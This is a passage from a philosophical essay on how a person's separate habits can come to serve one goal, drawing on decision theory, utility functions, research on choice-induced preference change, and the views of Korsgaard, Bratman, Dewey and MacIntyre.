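This seems to me a good reply to the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to sure losses. Its drawback is that her choices depend on her past. She refuses the egg less a dollar today, although she might have accepted it in exchange for the album if she had never owned the egg. In this series of trades, as an objector could point out, she acts after the first trade just as if she ranked the album above the egg less a dollar. But on another day she might keep the egg, so her choices need not reveal a single ranking. Thornley adds that Johan Gustafsson's careful money-pump arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

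It is also unclear how much incoherence hurts people in practice. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) cites a review that found little evidence that it harms people's wealth, health or happiness. Traders rarely know someone's preferences well enough to exploit them.

### Two habits and one function

A small example shows what a utility function requires of habits. When the woman is at the bridge (B), she always goes to the wood (X) rather than the marsh (Y), but when she is at the chapel (C), she always goes to the marsh instead.

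Suppose that only the place where she ends up counts as the outcome, and that her preferences are strict. Her habit at the bridge requires *u*(X) > *u*(Y) and her habit at the chapel requires *u*(Y) > *u*(X), so no function satisfies both. If we drop strictness and let *u*(X) = *u*(Y), the function is consistent with her habits but explains neither, since it is equally consistent with her doing the opposite.

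If the route also counts as part of the outcome, many functions fit. One, the bare function, gives 1 to whatever she habitually does and 0 to the alternative. Another, the distance function, scores both places 5 and subtracts a point for each mile she walks to get there.

| Walk | Bare function | Distance function |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge to wood, 1 mile (her habit) | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Bridge to marsh, 3 miles | 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
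| Chapel to marsh, 1 mile (her habit) | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Chapel to wood, 3 miles | 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

Both functions fit everything she has done, but only the distance function unifies her habits. It scores the wood the same from the bridge as from the chapel, and it counts a mile the same on every path. We can therefore also use it to predict what she would do if things changed. If someone laid a boardwalk that brought the marsh within half a mile of the bridge, going there would score 4½, and she should start going to the marsh from both places. The bare function only lists her habits as numbers. We could write one like it for any behaviour, which makes it hard to infer an agent's goal from what it does.

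### What counts as an outcome

The philosopher John Broome saw that this problem affects decision theory as a whole. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes moderate Humeans, who agree with David Hume that no preference is irrational by itself but think that some combinations of preferences are, such as intransitive ones. He argues that they can't consistently limit irrationality to combinations.

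Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem circular. But Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative was mountaineering, though not when it was Rome. Staying at home therefore counts as two different outcomes, and his ranking is consistent. From best to worst, it is: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

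If Maurice may divide outcomes this way, anyone may, and transitivity no longer rules anything out. Broome's solution was to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A moderate Humean can't accept this, because it implies that some preferences are irrational by themselves.

James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by asking what Maurice cares about. He proposes asking Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative was Rome. If Maurice would rather stay at home, his explanation is sincere. Mamou objects that other people could have equally good reasons and fail this test. Mauricette, for example, makes the same three choices as Maurice because she loves skiing, loves cities even more, and feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story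 implies that she would ever prefer home to the mountains.

A new description can also save an axiom too easily. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who takes the medium piece of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when offered only the small and the medium. We can make her consistent by saying that a medium piece is a different outcome when there is a larger one on the plate. But then the two plates have no outcomes in common, and the axiom holds only because there is nothing to compare. The bare function has the same defect. It treats the wood reached from the bridge and the wood reached from the chapel as unrelated outcomes, so her two habits can neither conflict nor agree.

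The best-known problem for independence shows how hard it is to redescribe outcomes fairly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. We then replace the $2,400 on those 66 tickets with nothing in both options. Now many of them prefer 33 chances of $2,500 to 34 chances of $2,400, and holding both preferences violates independence. A defender of the axiom can say that winning nothing is a worse outcome when it comes with regret at having given up certain money. Baccelli and Mongin reply that we must then count regret everywhere. Someone who took the certain $2,400 could also regret it if she drew a ticket that would have won $2,500. Once we include all the regrets, it is no longer obvious that the axiom holds.

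They conclude that the best guide to what counts as an outcome is what the agent cares about, and that we should develop any redescription into a proper theory before relying on it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the simple rule of expected utility and constraining the utility function instead. The distance function is a modest example of this. It distinguishes routes only by their length, and anyone can check whether length matters to her by building a boardwalk.

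So the existence of a utility function does little to show that habits are unified. Showing that they are depends mostly on limits on what may count as a different outcome, and the theorem doesn't supply those limits. If they come from what the agent cares about, as Dreier thought, we need to know something about her goal before we can use the function to find it.

### Habits as stored values

Utility functions usually seem too elaborate to have much to do with habits. The woman doesn't calculate each morning how much a walk will contribute to her book, because she has learned to treat the walk as worthwhile. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* compares such stored evaluations to a cache, a table where a computer program saves results so it doesn't have to work them out again.

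We can sometimes detect an error in a cache by looking at a small part of it. If each entry in a table should be the sum of the previous two, and three successive entries are 3, 5 and 11, then something has gone wrong, whatever the rest of the table contains. Stored values have to agree in a similar way. Suppose an agent cares only about how things stand at the end. Write V(*s*, *t*) for the stored value of being in situation *s* at time *t*. It should equal the best value the agent can reach in one more step:

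V(*s*, *t*) = the largest V(*s′*, *t* + 1) among the situations *s′* that the agent can reach from *s*.

At the final time, V is the utility of the outcome. The essay illustrates this with a game in which a player has ten turns to change one whole number into another, and scores points for the number she ends with. From 23, she can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay at 23. The value of having 23 after five turns therefore equals the largest value that any of those four numbers has after six turns.

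This rule is the same whatever the final values are, so we can discover that an agent's stored values serve *no* final end without first guessing what that end is. If only the final place matters, the woman's habits at the bridge and the chapel break the rule, because one stores the wood as better than the marsh and the other stores the reverse. Longer circles break it too. An agent that always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie can't be maximising the value of what it ends up with, unless it values all three equally. With enough such circles, it would have to value everything equally, and its "goal" would be compatible with any behaviour.

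Stored values also explain how a habit can outlast its usefulness. People pick up evaluations from others as well as from experience, and some of these spread without serving the ends of the people who hold them. The woman might keep feeling that Latin is worth an hour a day after she has read the last old catalogue. If the book is her only end, this is an error she has not yet corrected. But she may have come to love Latin for its own sake, and the stored value alone doesn't show which is true.

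The test is much weaker if what happens along the way also matters. A comment on the essay gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also wants always to act honourably. Bob isn't confused, but if we judge him only by his final bank balance, his values don't agree, because he turns down profitable lies. We could represent him by a function that also gives points for each step, but if we may choose those points freely, we can make *any* set of stored values agree. As with the two walks, we have to limit what counts before we can learn anything from agreement.

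### Acting on two goals at once

Besides stopping habits from contradicting each other, a single goal can produce behaviour that averaging the habits would not. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, imagine a rat that wants a big piece of cheese straight ahead. In one situation it also wants a small blue piece to one side, and in another, a small pink piece to the other side. It has a good route for each situation. Averaging the two routes takes the rat straight to the big cheese, and it misses both small pieces. If we first combine the *goals*, so that the rat wants all three pieces, it will zigzag and collect them all.

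Suppose the big cheese is 10 metres ahead and the small pieces are halfway there, one 3 metres to the left and the other 3 metres to the right. The average of the two original routes is 10 metres long and passes 3 metres from each small piece. A rat that visits both small pieces on the way walks about 17.7 metres, including 6 metres directly across, which neither original route included. Even if we knew both original routes perfectly, we couldn't find the new one by blending them. We would have to know what each original route was for and where the cheese was.

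This gives us a way to distinguish habits that merely coexist from habits that serve one goal. Suppose the woman's brother falls ill in the week the orchids flower. Working on her book would keep her on the hills all day, and caring for him would keep her indoors. If she blends the two habits, she spends the morning on one and the afternoon on the other. If she acts on a combined goal, she may bring a few stems home in water and draw them at his bedside, which is not a mixture of what she would do for each goal separately. It was still unclear how an inclusive end could settle anything when two parts of a life compete. Sometimes it can lead her to a plan that serves both. When no such plan exists, she still has to know how much of one is worth how much of the other.

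Goals can also require habits to match, and separate scores can't always express this. Suppose she wants to arrange both volumes of her book by season or both by family, and dislikes only a mixture. If each volume has its own score and we add them, then:

- Both by season must beat season followed by family, so the second volume scores higher by season.
- Both by family must beat family followed by season, so the second volume scores higher by family.

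These requirements contradict each other. A function that scores the whole book avoids the contradiction by giving 1 for a match and 0 for a mixture. Abel and Ho describe a more general result about *reward functions*, which researchers use to give goals to artificial learning systems. If the reward for each moment depends only on the latest experience, then for some sets of acceptable ways of behaving, no reward function can separate them from the unacceptable ones. A habit can therefore belong to a unified pattern even if it has no value of its own that explains why it belongs.

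### A fixed function and a growing end

Peirce's developing purpose still looks very different from a utility function. A complete function already ranks every outcome, including arrangements of the book that the woman has never considered. Her purpose at forty excluded a heap of loose sheets, but did not yet favour arranging the book by season over arranging it by family. The theorem doesn't settle which account is right, because its axioms concern the preferences someone holds at one time and allow a different function every year.

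Someone who believes in a fixed utility function can reply that her goal never changed: she always valued accurate drawing above pretty drawing, and she learned this about herself during her years on the hills. Some apparent changes of heart are like this. For example, a person who tries olives for the first time may discover that she likes them.

The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a reason to doubt that all growth is discovery. In *Aspiration* (2018), she considers a student who doesn't yet value classical music for its own sake but takes a music appreciation class because she wants to. The student knows she can't fully explain what is good about the music. Callard calls her reason for taking the class "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a value she only partly grasps.

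If the student were only discovering a fixed taste, a dull evening at a Brahms concert would be evidence that she didn't like Brahms. As an aspiring listener, she may instead conclude that she listened badly and should try again. A defender of the fixed function could say that she has always wanted to be a cultivated person, but this wish would make her ambitious rather than aspiring, in Callard's sense, and she couldn't learn from it what to listen for.

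Callard's example doesn't refute the reply by itself, since the student might have a hidden capacity for enjoying Brahms that emerges only with practice. The reply has more trouble with lives that could have gone differently. If the woman had preferred her German teacher, she might have come to love German poetry and found botanical drawing tedious. Both the botanist and the reader of poetry would say that they had learned what was worth doing. If both were learning about the same fixed function, and it ranked one pursuit above the other, then one of them was mistaken, but we couldn't tell which from either life. We could say that the function assigns value only to being absorbed in *something*, which would keep it fixed, but then it would explain almost nothing about her habits.

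The reply also assumes that she already had a complete ranking to discover. Walasek and Brown argue that people have no such ranking, even for everyday choices. In their view, people compare options by "covering values" that vary with the situation, and no common scale connects these values. For example, one candidate for an academic job has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while another has 40 and 7. A committee can easily say who is the better researcher and who is the better teacher. But Walasek and Brown deny that any further quantity, such as "academic quality", determines whether 22 extra citation points outweigh 3 extra teaching points.

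People are inconsistent when they put a price on health or safety, and adding an option to a list can change which of the others they prefer. In one experiment, what people would pay to avoid pain depended strongly on how much money they had available. This last finding doesn't rule out a single scale, because each pound may matter less to someone who has more of them.

Without a common scale, a person can still choose by counting how many of her values favour each option, but this can lead her in a circle. Suppose the woman considers arranging her book by season, by place or by family:

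| What matters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease for walkers | Season | Place | Family |
| Botany | Family | Season | Place |
| Local history | Place | Family | Season |

Two of the three considerations favour season over place, two favour place over family, and two favour family over season. Her overall preferences are therefore circular, even though each consideration ranks the options consistently. Walasek and Brown connect such cases with a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining rankings.

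There is also evidence for a common currency. Brain imaging studies have found that the same regions respond to the subjective value of money, food, smells and faces, and in one of these studies, activity tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces. Walasek and Brown think they can explain these results without a common currency, but acknowledge that it is hard to prove no common scale exists. Their argument also leaves out choices between gambles, the subject of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Their evidence does make it less likely that people have a complete and stable ranking, but it doesn't show that ends grow, since someone could have several separate values that never change.

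Incomplete preferences model growth better than a fixed function does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, but most decision theorists think it should be possible to complete them without violating the other axioms. At forty, the woman prefers arranging her book by season or by family to leaving it as loose sheets, but she doesn't rank the two arrangements, and a slightly cheaper printer for one wouldn't lead her to prefer it. At forty-five, she prefers family. This reverses none of her earlier preferences, so her later end settles a choice that her earlier one left open. If she becomes a solicitor, however, she reverses many of them.

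The model is too strict, because people also grow by giving up preferences they once held firmly. It is also too lenient, because she could have filled the same gap by settling the arrangement with a coin toss and sticking to the result, without coming to understand any better what she was doing.

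## Unity that the agent makes for itself

If the woman settles the arrangement of her book with a coin toss and sticks to the result, every later drawing has a right place and a wrong one. Her decision supplies a standard that her earlier preferences did not contain. Some philosophers think agents get much of their unity this way. If they are right, a person herself provides the goal that unifies her habits, so we should not look for it in her biology or her past.

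### One body, many wants

Christine Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), began from the fact that a person has only one body. When the woman's brother falls ill in the week the orchids flower, she can't be both at his bedside and on the hills at noon. Korsgaard argued that to settle such conflicts, a person has to deliberate as if she were something over and above her desires, choosing among them. She can do this without having a hidden inner self. Even if the two halves of someone's brain wanted different things, they would have to agree on what to do, because they share one body. So a person has to be one agent because she has to act, not because she first discovers that she is one. Since most things worth doing take time, she also has to treat the person who will finish them as herself.

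A hungry and thirsty rat also has only one body, and perhaps its stronger urge simply wins. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard held that if a person's strongest urge won in this way, the result would be something that happened in her, not something she did. This is plausible for creatures that can step back from their wants, but it means that the argument depends mostly on reflection and only slightly on having a single body.

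The argument also doesn't establish a unifying goal. The woman could settle every conflict by caring for her brother on even dates and spending odd ones drawing. She would then have a single standpoint from which to decide, but no goal that both activities served.

### Plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman described a more specific way in which people unify their conduct, by making plans. Suppose the woman decides in January to spend the second week of June drawing orchids on the north slope. When a cousin invites her to the coast for that week, she doesn't have to weigh the two trips, because her plan already rules out the visit. The plan also requires her to solve further problems, such as who will sit with her brother. And she doesn't reconsider it every morning, as she might if it were only a desire.

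Plans are usually partial. Someone who plans in January to draw orchids may not have decided which to draw first. Peirce similarly thought that a person's ends are never all explicit. Bratman argued that people need plans because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate what they do in June with what they and others do in May. He also recognised general plans, which he called policies, such as walking every day before breakfast, so a policy can govern a habit directly.

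This account explains very well how the woman who decided on a book keeps her habits unified. It is less helpful for the woman whose habits converged before she had any plan, because she needed a goal before she could plan.

### Reading a goal into the past

Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, suggests where such a goal could come from. The hypothesis is that people get many of their values by interpreting their own past behaviour as if a coherent agent had produced it, and then adopting that imaginary agent's goals. In the woman's case, it would work like this:

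1. She begins with habits that she picked up for unrelated reasons.
2. Her friend's question makes her look back and ask what a coherent person would have been after in living this way. Someone writing a book on the local plants would have done nearly all of it, although nobody had been writing one.
3. She adopts the answer as her own goal.
4. Her behaviour changes to suit it. She starts dating her drawings, visits a marsh she had always ignored, and goes out one evening to hear a botanist.
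5. Some years later she looks back again, at a record that now includes these changes. Someone with this record would care most about the plants that are vanishing from the drained fields, so she makes them the centre of the book, and the process continues from there.

In this way, a goal can arise after the habits it unifies without acting on the past. The book explains why she kept up her Latin after her friend's visit and what she read, though not why she learned the language. The hypothesis also predicts that she would have stayed at home if the botanist had lectured the year before the visit.

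Unlike Peirce's account, Benson-Tilsen's does not require an idea that was already at work in the early years. Even if only a bad knee and a poorly stocked library had drawn her habits together, the woman could still look back on them, see what looked like the life of a botanist, and become one. Benson-Tilsen also allows the process to be continuous. Each time she stopped at a ditch, she might have inferred that she was interested in plants, and these small interpretations could have drawn her habits together long before anyone mentioned a book.

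The same process might produce more common goals. People avoid pain, illness, getting lost and being trapped, all of which resemble death in some way. Someone who asked what this avoidance was for might conclude that it was for staying alive. A man who has spent years making money for other purposes might conclude that money was the point. People may also interpret one another. If a mother snatches her toddler's hand away from a glass sculpture, the toddler learns that the sculpture matters and may come to value it too.

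Benson-Tilsen admits that it is hard to derive distinctive predictions from the hypothesis. One possible test compares it with the idea that people only pretend to hold values to impress others. Someone pretending should mostly stop when nobody is watching, whereas someone who has adopted a goal should continue.

### Small favours and large ones

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a similar idea, self-perception theory, in the 1960s. He thought that when our feelings are unclear to us, we infer them from our behaviour, much as we infer other people's feelings from theirs. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, give the example of a shopper who can't remember whether she likes a certain shampoo but remembers buying it. She concludes that she must like it and buys it again. She may have forgotten that she was in a hurry that day, or that the shampoo was on special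 offer.

Psychologists have often used Bem's theory to explain the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had someone ask Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, somebody else asked them to put up a large, ugly billboard saying "Drive Carefully" in front of their houses. About 76 per cent agreed, compared with 17 per cent of householders who were asked only about the billboard. Even signing a petition to keep California beautiful raised the figure to 47 per cent. Perhaps the householders had concluded that they were the kind of people who support good causes.

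If this explanation is right, a favour should have less effect when there is an obvious outside reason for doing it. Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, reports that the technique works less well if experimenters pay people for the first favour, or if the person asking is disabled and almost anyone would help. Refusing a favour should also have the opposite effect from granting one. *To comply or not comply* tested this by asking 30 people to answer 8 questions by telephone, which nearly everyone will do, and 32 others to answer 50, which nearly everyone refuses. Another organisation then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Compared with people who had received no earlier call, the first group agreed more often and the second less often.

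Dolinski nevertheless rejects the explanation. Most attempts to show that the first favour changes people's view of themselves have failed. In the one success he knows of, people who wrote a short statement in support of the homeless rated themselves as more altruistic immediately afterwards, and these ratings predicted whether they would help when someone telephoned days later. But researchers who waited even a day to measure such a change have not found one. Dolinski also had 12 students record every request they received in a diary. They averaged 9.3 requests a day and agreed to 76 per cent. Another 12, who reported their requests by text message, averaged 11.8 a day and agreed to 62 per cent. If each answer changed the students' view of themselves, that view would change back and forth several times a day.

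This is a strong objection to the idea that one small favour can reshape someone's self-image for two weeks, though Małgorzata Gamian-Wilk still defends a role for self-image in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*. Dolinski's diaries are weaker evidence against the idea that people draw conclusions about themselves from a long record, since a few exceptions would hardly change how someone sees themselves after six years of morning walks. But experiments with a single favour were never good evidence for that idea either. The foot-in-the-door effect itself may also be fragile. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated one of the original experiments for *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

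Sometimes a good act makes people behave worse afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. In an experiment that Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001, people who had first been able to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. They may have felt they had already shown they were not prejudiced. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges such findings, which are a problem for the hypothesis. After a hard month of drawing, the woman might think "I am evidently a botanist" and draw more, or "I have done my share" and take a holiday. Both are interpretations of her past, so we can't predict what she will do without knowing which she will choose.

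### Do people come to like what they choose?

Psychologists have also studied how choosing affects preferences. In 1956, Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. They tended to rate the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was that giving up something good is uncomfortable, so people persuade themselves that they have not lost much. Bem thought people instead inferred what they liked from their choice.

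Chen and Risen (2010) showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose the woman's real liking for an orchid print is 6 out of 10 and for a gentian print 4, but on a distracted morning she scores both 5. She then chooses the orchid. Later she scores the prints more carefully and gives them 6 and 4. The scores have moved 2 points apart only because her first ones were inaccurate. Her choice didn't cause the change, but it is evidence of which way the scores were likely to move.

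To measure the problem, Chen and Risen had students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some students made this choice before the second ranking. The others made it afterwards, so their choice could not have affected that ranking. The table gives the average number of places by which the chosen and rejected prints moved apart.

| Experiment | Chose between the rankings | Chose after both rankings |
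|---|---|---|
| First (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

So about four-fifths of the apparent effect in the first experiment, and half in the second, occurred without any choice to cause it. The remaining difference was well within chance in the first experiment and on the edge of significance in the second (*p* = 0.06). Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the theorem behind the criticism is false as stated, although a more limited version holds. The experiments don't depend on the theorem, so they still show that the problem is real.

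Researchers then designed better tests. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do decisions shape preference?*, had people choose blindly between holiday destinations, so their existing preferences could not guide them. People still rated a destination higher after they believed they had chosen it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that selective publication explained it. So choosing something probably makes people like it a little more.

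It is less clear whether this lasts. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked people to choose between holiday destinations they had rated equally. Two and a half to three years later, people still rated the places they had chosen higher, whereas choices a computer made for them had no such effect. But only nine people in each group came back for the later ratings. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked students to choose between two imaginary jobs. By the time they decided, their views about salaries, commutes and private offices had shifted to favour the job they chose. The shift had gone a week later in one experiment with 28 students, and it faded within 15 minutes in another with 82.

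These results may be compatible, because Sharot and colleagues measured liking for particular places while Simon and colleagues measured general preferences. A goal such as recording the local plants is general, so the result from Simon and colleagues is more relevant to the hypothesis about imputed goals, and it counts against that hypothesis.

Much of the change also seems to happen too early for people to be interpreting what they have done. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) had 178 people choose between snacks, and two of the three groups rated both snacks while they were choosing. In these groups the ratings had already moved apart by 4.0 and 6.5 points out of 100, and afterwards the gap shrank to about 2. People seem to exaggerate the difference between two options to make up their minds. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*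 reports, from seven experiments with 189 infants, that babies who can't yet talk also turn away from what they did not choose, though they are unlikely to be asking themselves what a coherent agent would have wanted.

A large experiment by Alós-Ferrer and Granic found that choosing a gamble had no effect on whether people picked it later. They offered people pairs of gambles for real money and made one gamble in each pair obviously better, so that they could decide at random whether a person would choose or reject a particular gamble. They then paired that gamble with a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had earlier chosen the gambles picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times. This counts against the idea that choosing something automatically makes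 us like it. Bem would still expect this result, because people who took the obviously better gamble knew why they had taken it and had nothing to learn from the choice about their tastes.

These experiments make it credible that actions can influence later preferences. They give little support to the particular process that Benson-Tilsen describes, because none of them followed someone who looked back over several years and adopted a life's work.

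### Which goal, and why adopt it?

The woman's habits also fit a devotion to health or to solitude, and an outside observer may be unable to tell which she was pursuing. If she is choosing a goal for the future, she doesn't have to find the one true account of her past, but something must still lead her to one interpretation over another. Benson-Tilsen quotes Sam Eisenstat's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion", and leaves open what the criterion is. The essay's example of snakes shows the difficulty. Infants pay special attention to snakes, and an older child might explain this by supposing that snakes are dangerous, but the same attention would also fit the conclusion that they are good to eat.

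Closeness of fit to her past would be a bad criterion for choosing a goal, because a list of everything she had done would fit best. A useful goal must imply that some of what she did was clumsy or mistaken, such as drawing leaves without their teeth. Simplicity would help as a second criterion, but it would favour "solitude" over "a book on the local plants". Perhaps she chose the book because her friend suggested it, or because the idea delighted her. If it delighted her, she already cared about something before she interpreted her life, and this affected her interpretation. This answer is reasonable and compatible with the hypothesis, which is meant to explain only *many* of our values, but it implies that she didn't create her unity from nothing.

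It also seems wrong to adopt a goal merely because one has behaved as if one had it. A man who has drunk heavily for ten years could conclude that he lives to drink, but this would not give him a reason to continue. Bratman saw a similar problem, known as bootstrapping, with intentions. If merely intending to do something gave us a new reason to do it, we could make any foolish act sensible just by deciding on it.

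The woman has better reasons than the drinker. She can now read the old catalogues and has a shelf full of drawings, so a good book would take her much less effort than it would have ten years earlier. She is considering what her skills make possible from now on, so she isn't making the mistake of continuing with something because she has already put so much into it. Her walks may also have taught her that the plants are worth recording. In that case her past is evidence of a value rather than its source. If she had neither reason and wanted to write the book only because her life so far looks like an author's, the charge of bootstrapping would seem correct. The hypothesis could still be true, since people do adopt goals for bad reasons, but it would describe her conduct without justifying it.

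### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard wanted to justify unity as well as describe it. She argued that action is by its nature an attempt to unify oneself as an agent. Someone who acts in a divided way therefore fails by a standard that comes from acting itself, just as a house that lets in the rain is bad *as a house*.

David Enoch replied in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) by imagining someone who accepts Korsgaard's account of action but asks why he should care about being an agent. He calls himself a "shmagent", who does much the same things as an agent without aiming to constitute himself. Repeating what agents must do doesn't give him a reason to be one.

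Korsgaard's defenders say that a person can't opt out of being an agent, because asking for a reason is already deliberating, and he will have to do something whatever he decides. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give someone a reason to play it well. For example, a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess may have no reason to try to win.

Enoch seems right about this, at least about the kind of unity the woman has. Having to act may force her to settle conflicts as they arise, but people can do that without a life's work. If she asks why she should organise her life around the book, it would be odd to reply that she would otherwise be a defective agent. A better answer would mention the orchids. The objection doesn't affect the claim that people do in fact unify themselves through plans or interpretations.

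### Is the agent her own designer?

A critic could object that if the woman makes her own unity, she is its designer. After her friend's visit she has the book in mind and arranges her days around it, exactly like the woman who planned hers from the start. An ordinary intention explains everything she does for the book from then on. On this objection, the view would show only that an agent can become the designer of her habits later on, not how a goal can unify them without a designer.

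Defenders can reply that a designer has the end in mind before the arrangement exists, but nobody had the book in mind while the walks, the drawing and the Latin were coming together. She got the idea of the book from those habits. A designer must also already be a single agent with settled aims, whereas this view is supposed to explain how someone becomes such an agent. Korsgaard noticed that this looks paradoxical, because it seems a person would have to exist before she could make herself. Her solution was to compare a person with a living thing, which exists only by continually maintaining itself.

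In the later years the woman does design her habits in the ordinary sense, as the critic says. But the defenders are right that no one designed her life as a whole, since at each stage she planned only the next part, using what the earlier stages had left her. The view cannot explain the unity of a swallow's habits, because a swallow does not interpret its past. If a goal unifies those habits, it must come from somewhere else. The woman also had no adopted goal to unify her habits in the years before her friend's visit, unless she was already interpreting herself in small ways.

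## Habits held together by one another, without a further goal

Perhaps the woman's habits needed no goal in the years before her friend's visit. Her walks gave her things to draw, drawing taught her what to look for on the next walk, and Latin let her read what earlier observers had noticed. If each habit improved the others, that may have been all that unified them, and the book may have been one result.

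### Targets and harbours

Dewey's view of character as an "interpenetration of habits" rests on his idea that habits can act without our deciding to use them. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he argues that bad habits are a better guide to what habits are than our usual picture of tools kept in a box. A gambler's habit drives him to the table against his own resolutions, and Dewey thinks every habit has some force of this kind. He also thinks habits keep operating when nobody can see them. A man who can walk judges distances differently even while sitting still. Similarly, the woman's habit of drawing affects what she notices on a walk when she has left her pencils at home. If this is right, habits don't need a goal to set them in motion or bring them into contact.

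Habits unite to very different degrees. According to Dewey, the habits in a weak character merely alternate, whereas in a strong one each habit absorbs something from the others. Some people have "pigeon-hole" minds, with one set of standards for science and another for politics, and so avoid the strain of reconciling them.

In Dewey's account, aims come later than habits. People threw things and shot before there were any targets. They liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make shooting more effective and more interesting. Dewey calls an aim an "end-in-view", meaning a foreseen result that helps someone decide what to do now. A sailor steers for a harbour, but when he reaches it he will have to start doing something else.

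Ends-in-view often arise when something obstructs a habit. The woman may have started thinking about a book when her shelf was full and she could no longer find last year's orchid drawings among the loose sheets. The idea helped her sort the old drawings and choose the next ones. On this view, the idea of a book redirected habits that were already under way but did not bring them together.

However, habits can reinforce one another without being good, like those of the lonely man who drinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey thought we should test value judgments by acting on them and seeing whether they solve our problems with acceptable side effects. The drinking clearly fails this test. But leaving the teeth of a leaf out of a pretty drawing is a mistake only by the standards of a particular kind of drawing.

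### Playing chess for sweets

In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre finds such standards in what he calls *practices*, which are complex, cooperative activities with their own standards of excellence. People who try to meet these standards gain goods that belong to the activity, extend their abilities and change their ideas of what they are trying to achieve. Chess, architecture and farming are practices, but noughts and crosses, bricklaying and planting turnips are not.

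MacIntyre imagines a clever seven-year-old who doesn't want to learn chess but does want sweets. An adult offers the child fifty cents' worth for playing each week, and the same again for winning. As long as the sweets are the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. But the child may come to enjoy the analysis, imagination and competition that chess requires. A child who then cheats loses what makes the game worth playing. Sweets are an *external* good because the child could get them in other ways, whereas the pleasures and skills of chess are *internal* goods, which only chess or a very similar game can provide.

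Nobody has to settle the goal of a practice in advance. Medieval painters of saints did not aim at a likeness, but some fifteenth-century Flemish and German painters did. Rembrandt later combined their naturalism with the older tradition to make a new kind of icon. MacIntyre concludes that practices "never have a goal or goals fixed for all time".

This explains how the woman could acquire a standard before she had a plan. A beginner has to accept that her own judgement is poor, as someone new to Bartók's last quartets must in order to learn to hear what is in them. When the woman began correcting her leaves against the plates in old catalogues, she adopted the standards of botanical illustration. From then on, a smooth edge was a mistake by her own standards, even though she had no book in mind.

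But botanical illustration has this standard because readers need to see the teeth of a leaf to identify the plant. Farming, too, gets some of its standards from people's need to eat. Chess has no comparable outside purpose, so it makes internal goods look more self-sufficient than they are in many other practices.

MacIntyre himself did not think practices could unify a life. Mela (2024) explains in *Life's journeys* that MacIntyre saw that practices can make incompatible demands, and that someone who takes part in several might swing arbitrarily between them. In *After Virtue* (1981), he proposed that a life has the unity of a story, specifically a quest. A person on a quest does not know exactly what she is looking for, but she needs some idea of a final end to set out. Mela finds this account of the end somewhat circular, because MacIntyre says that the good life is one spent seeking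 the good life. MacIntyre later decided that he had been wrong to explain the human good in purely social terms, and held that practices depend on an end that human beings have by nature. So although he gives a detailed account of how activities can do without a fixed goal, he thinks that a whole life needs one.

### Mathematics that leads to more mathematics

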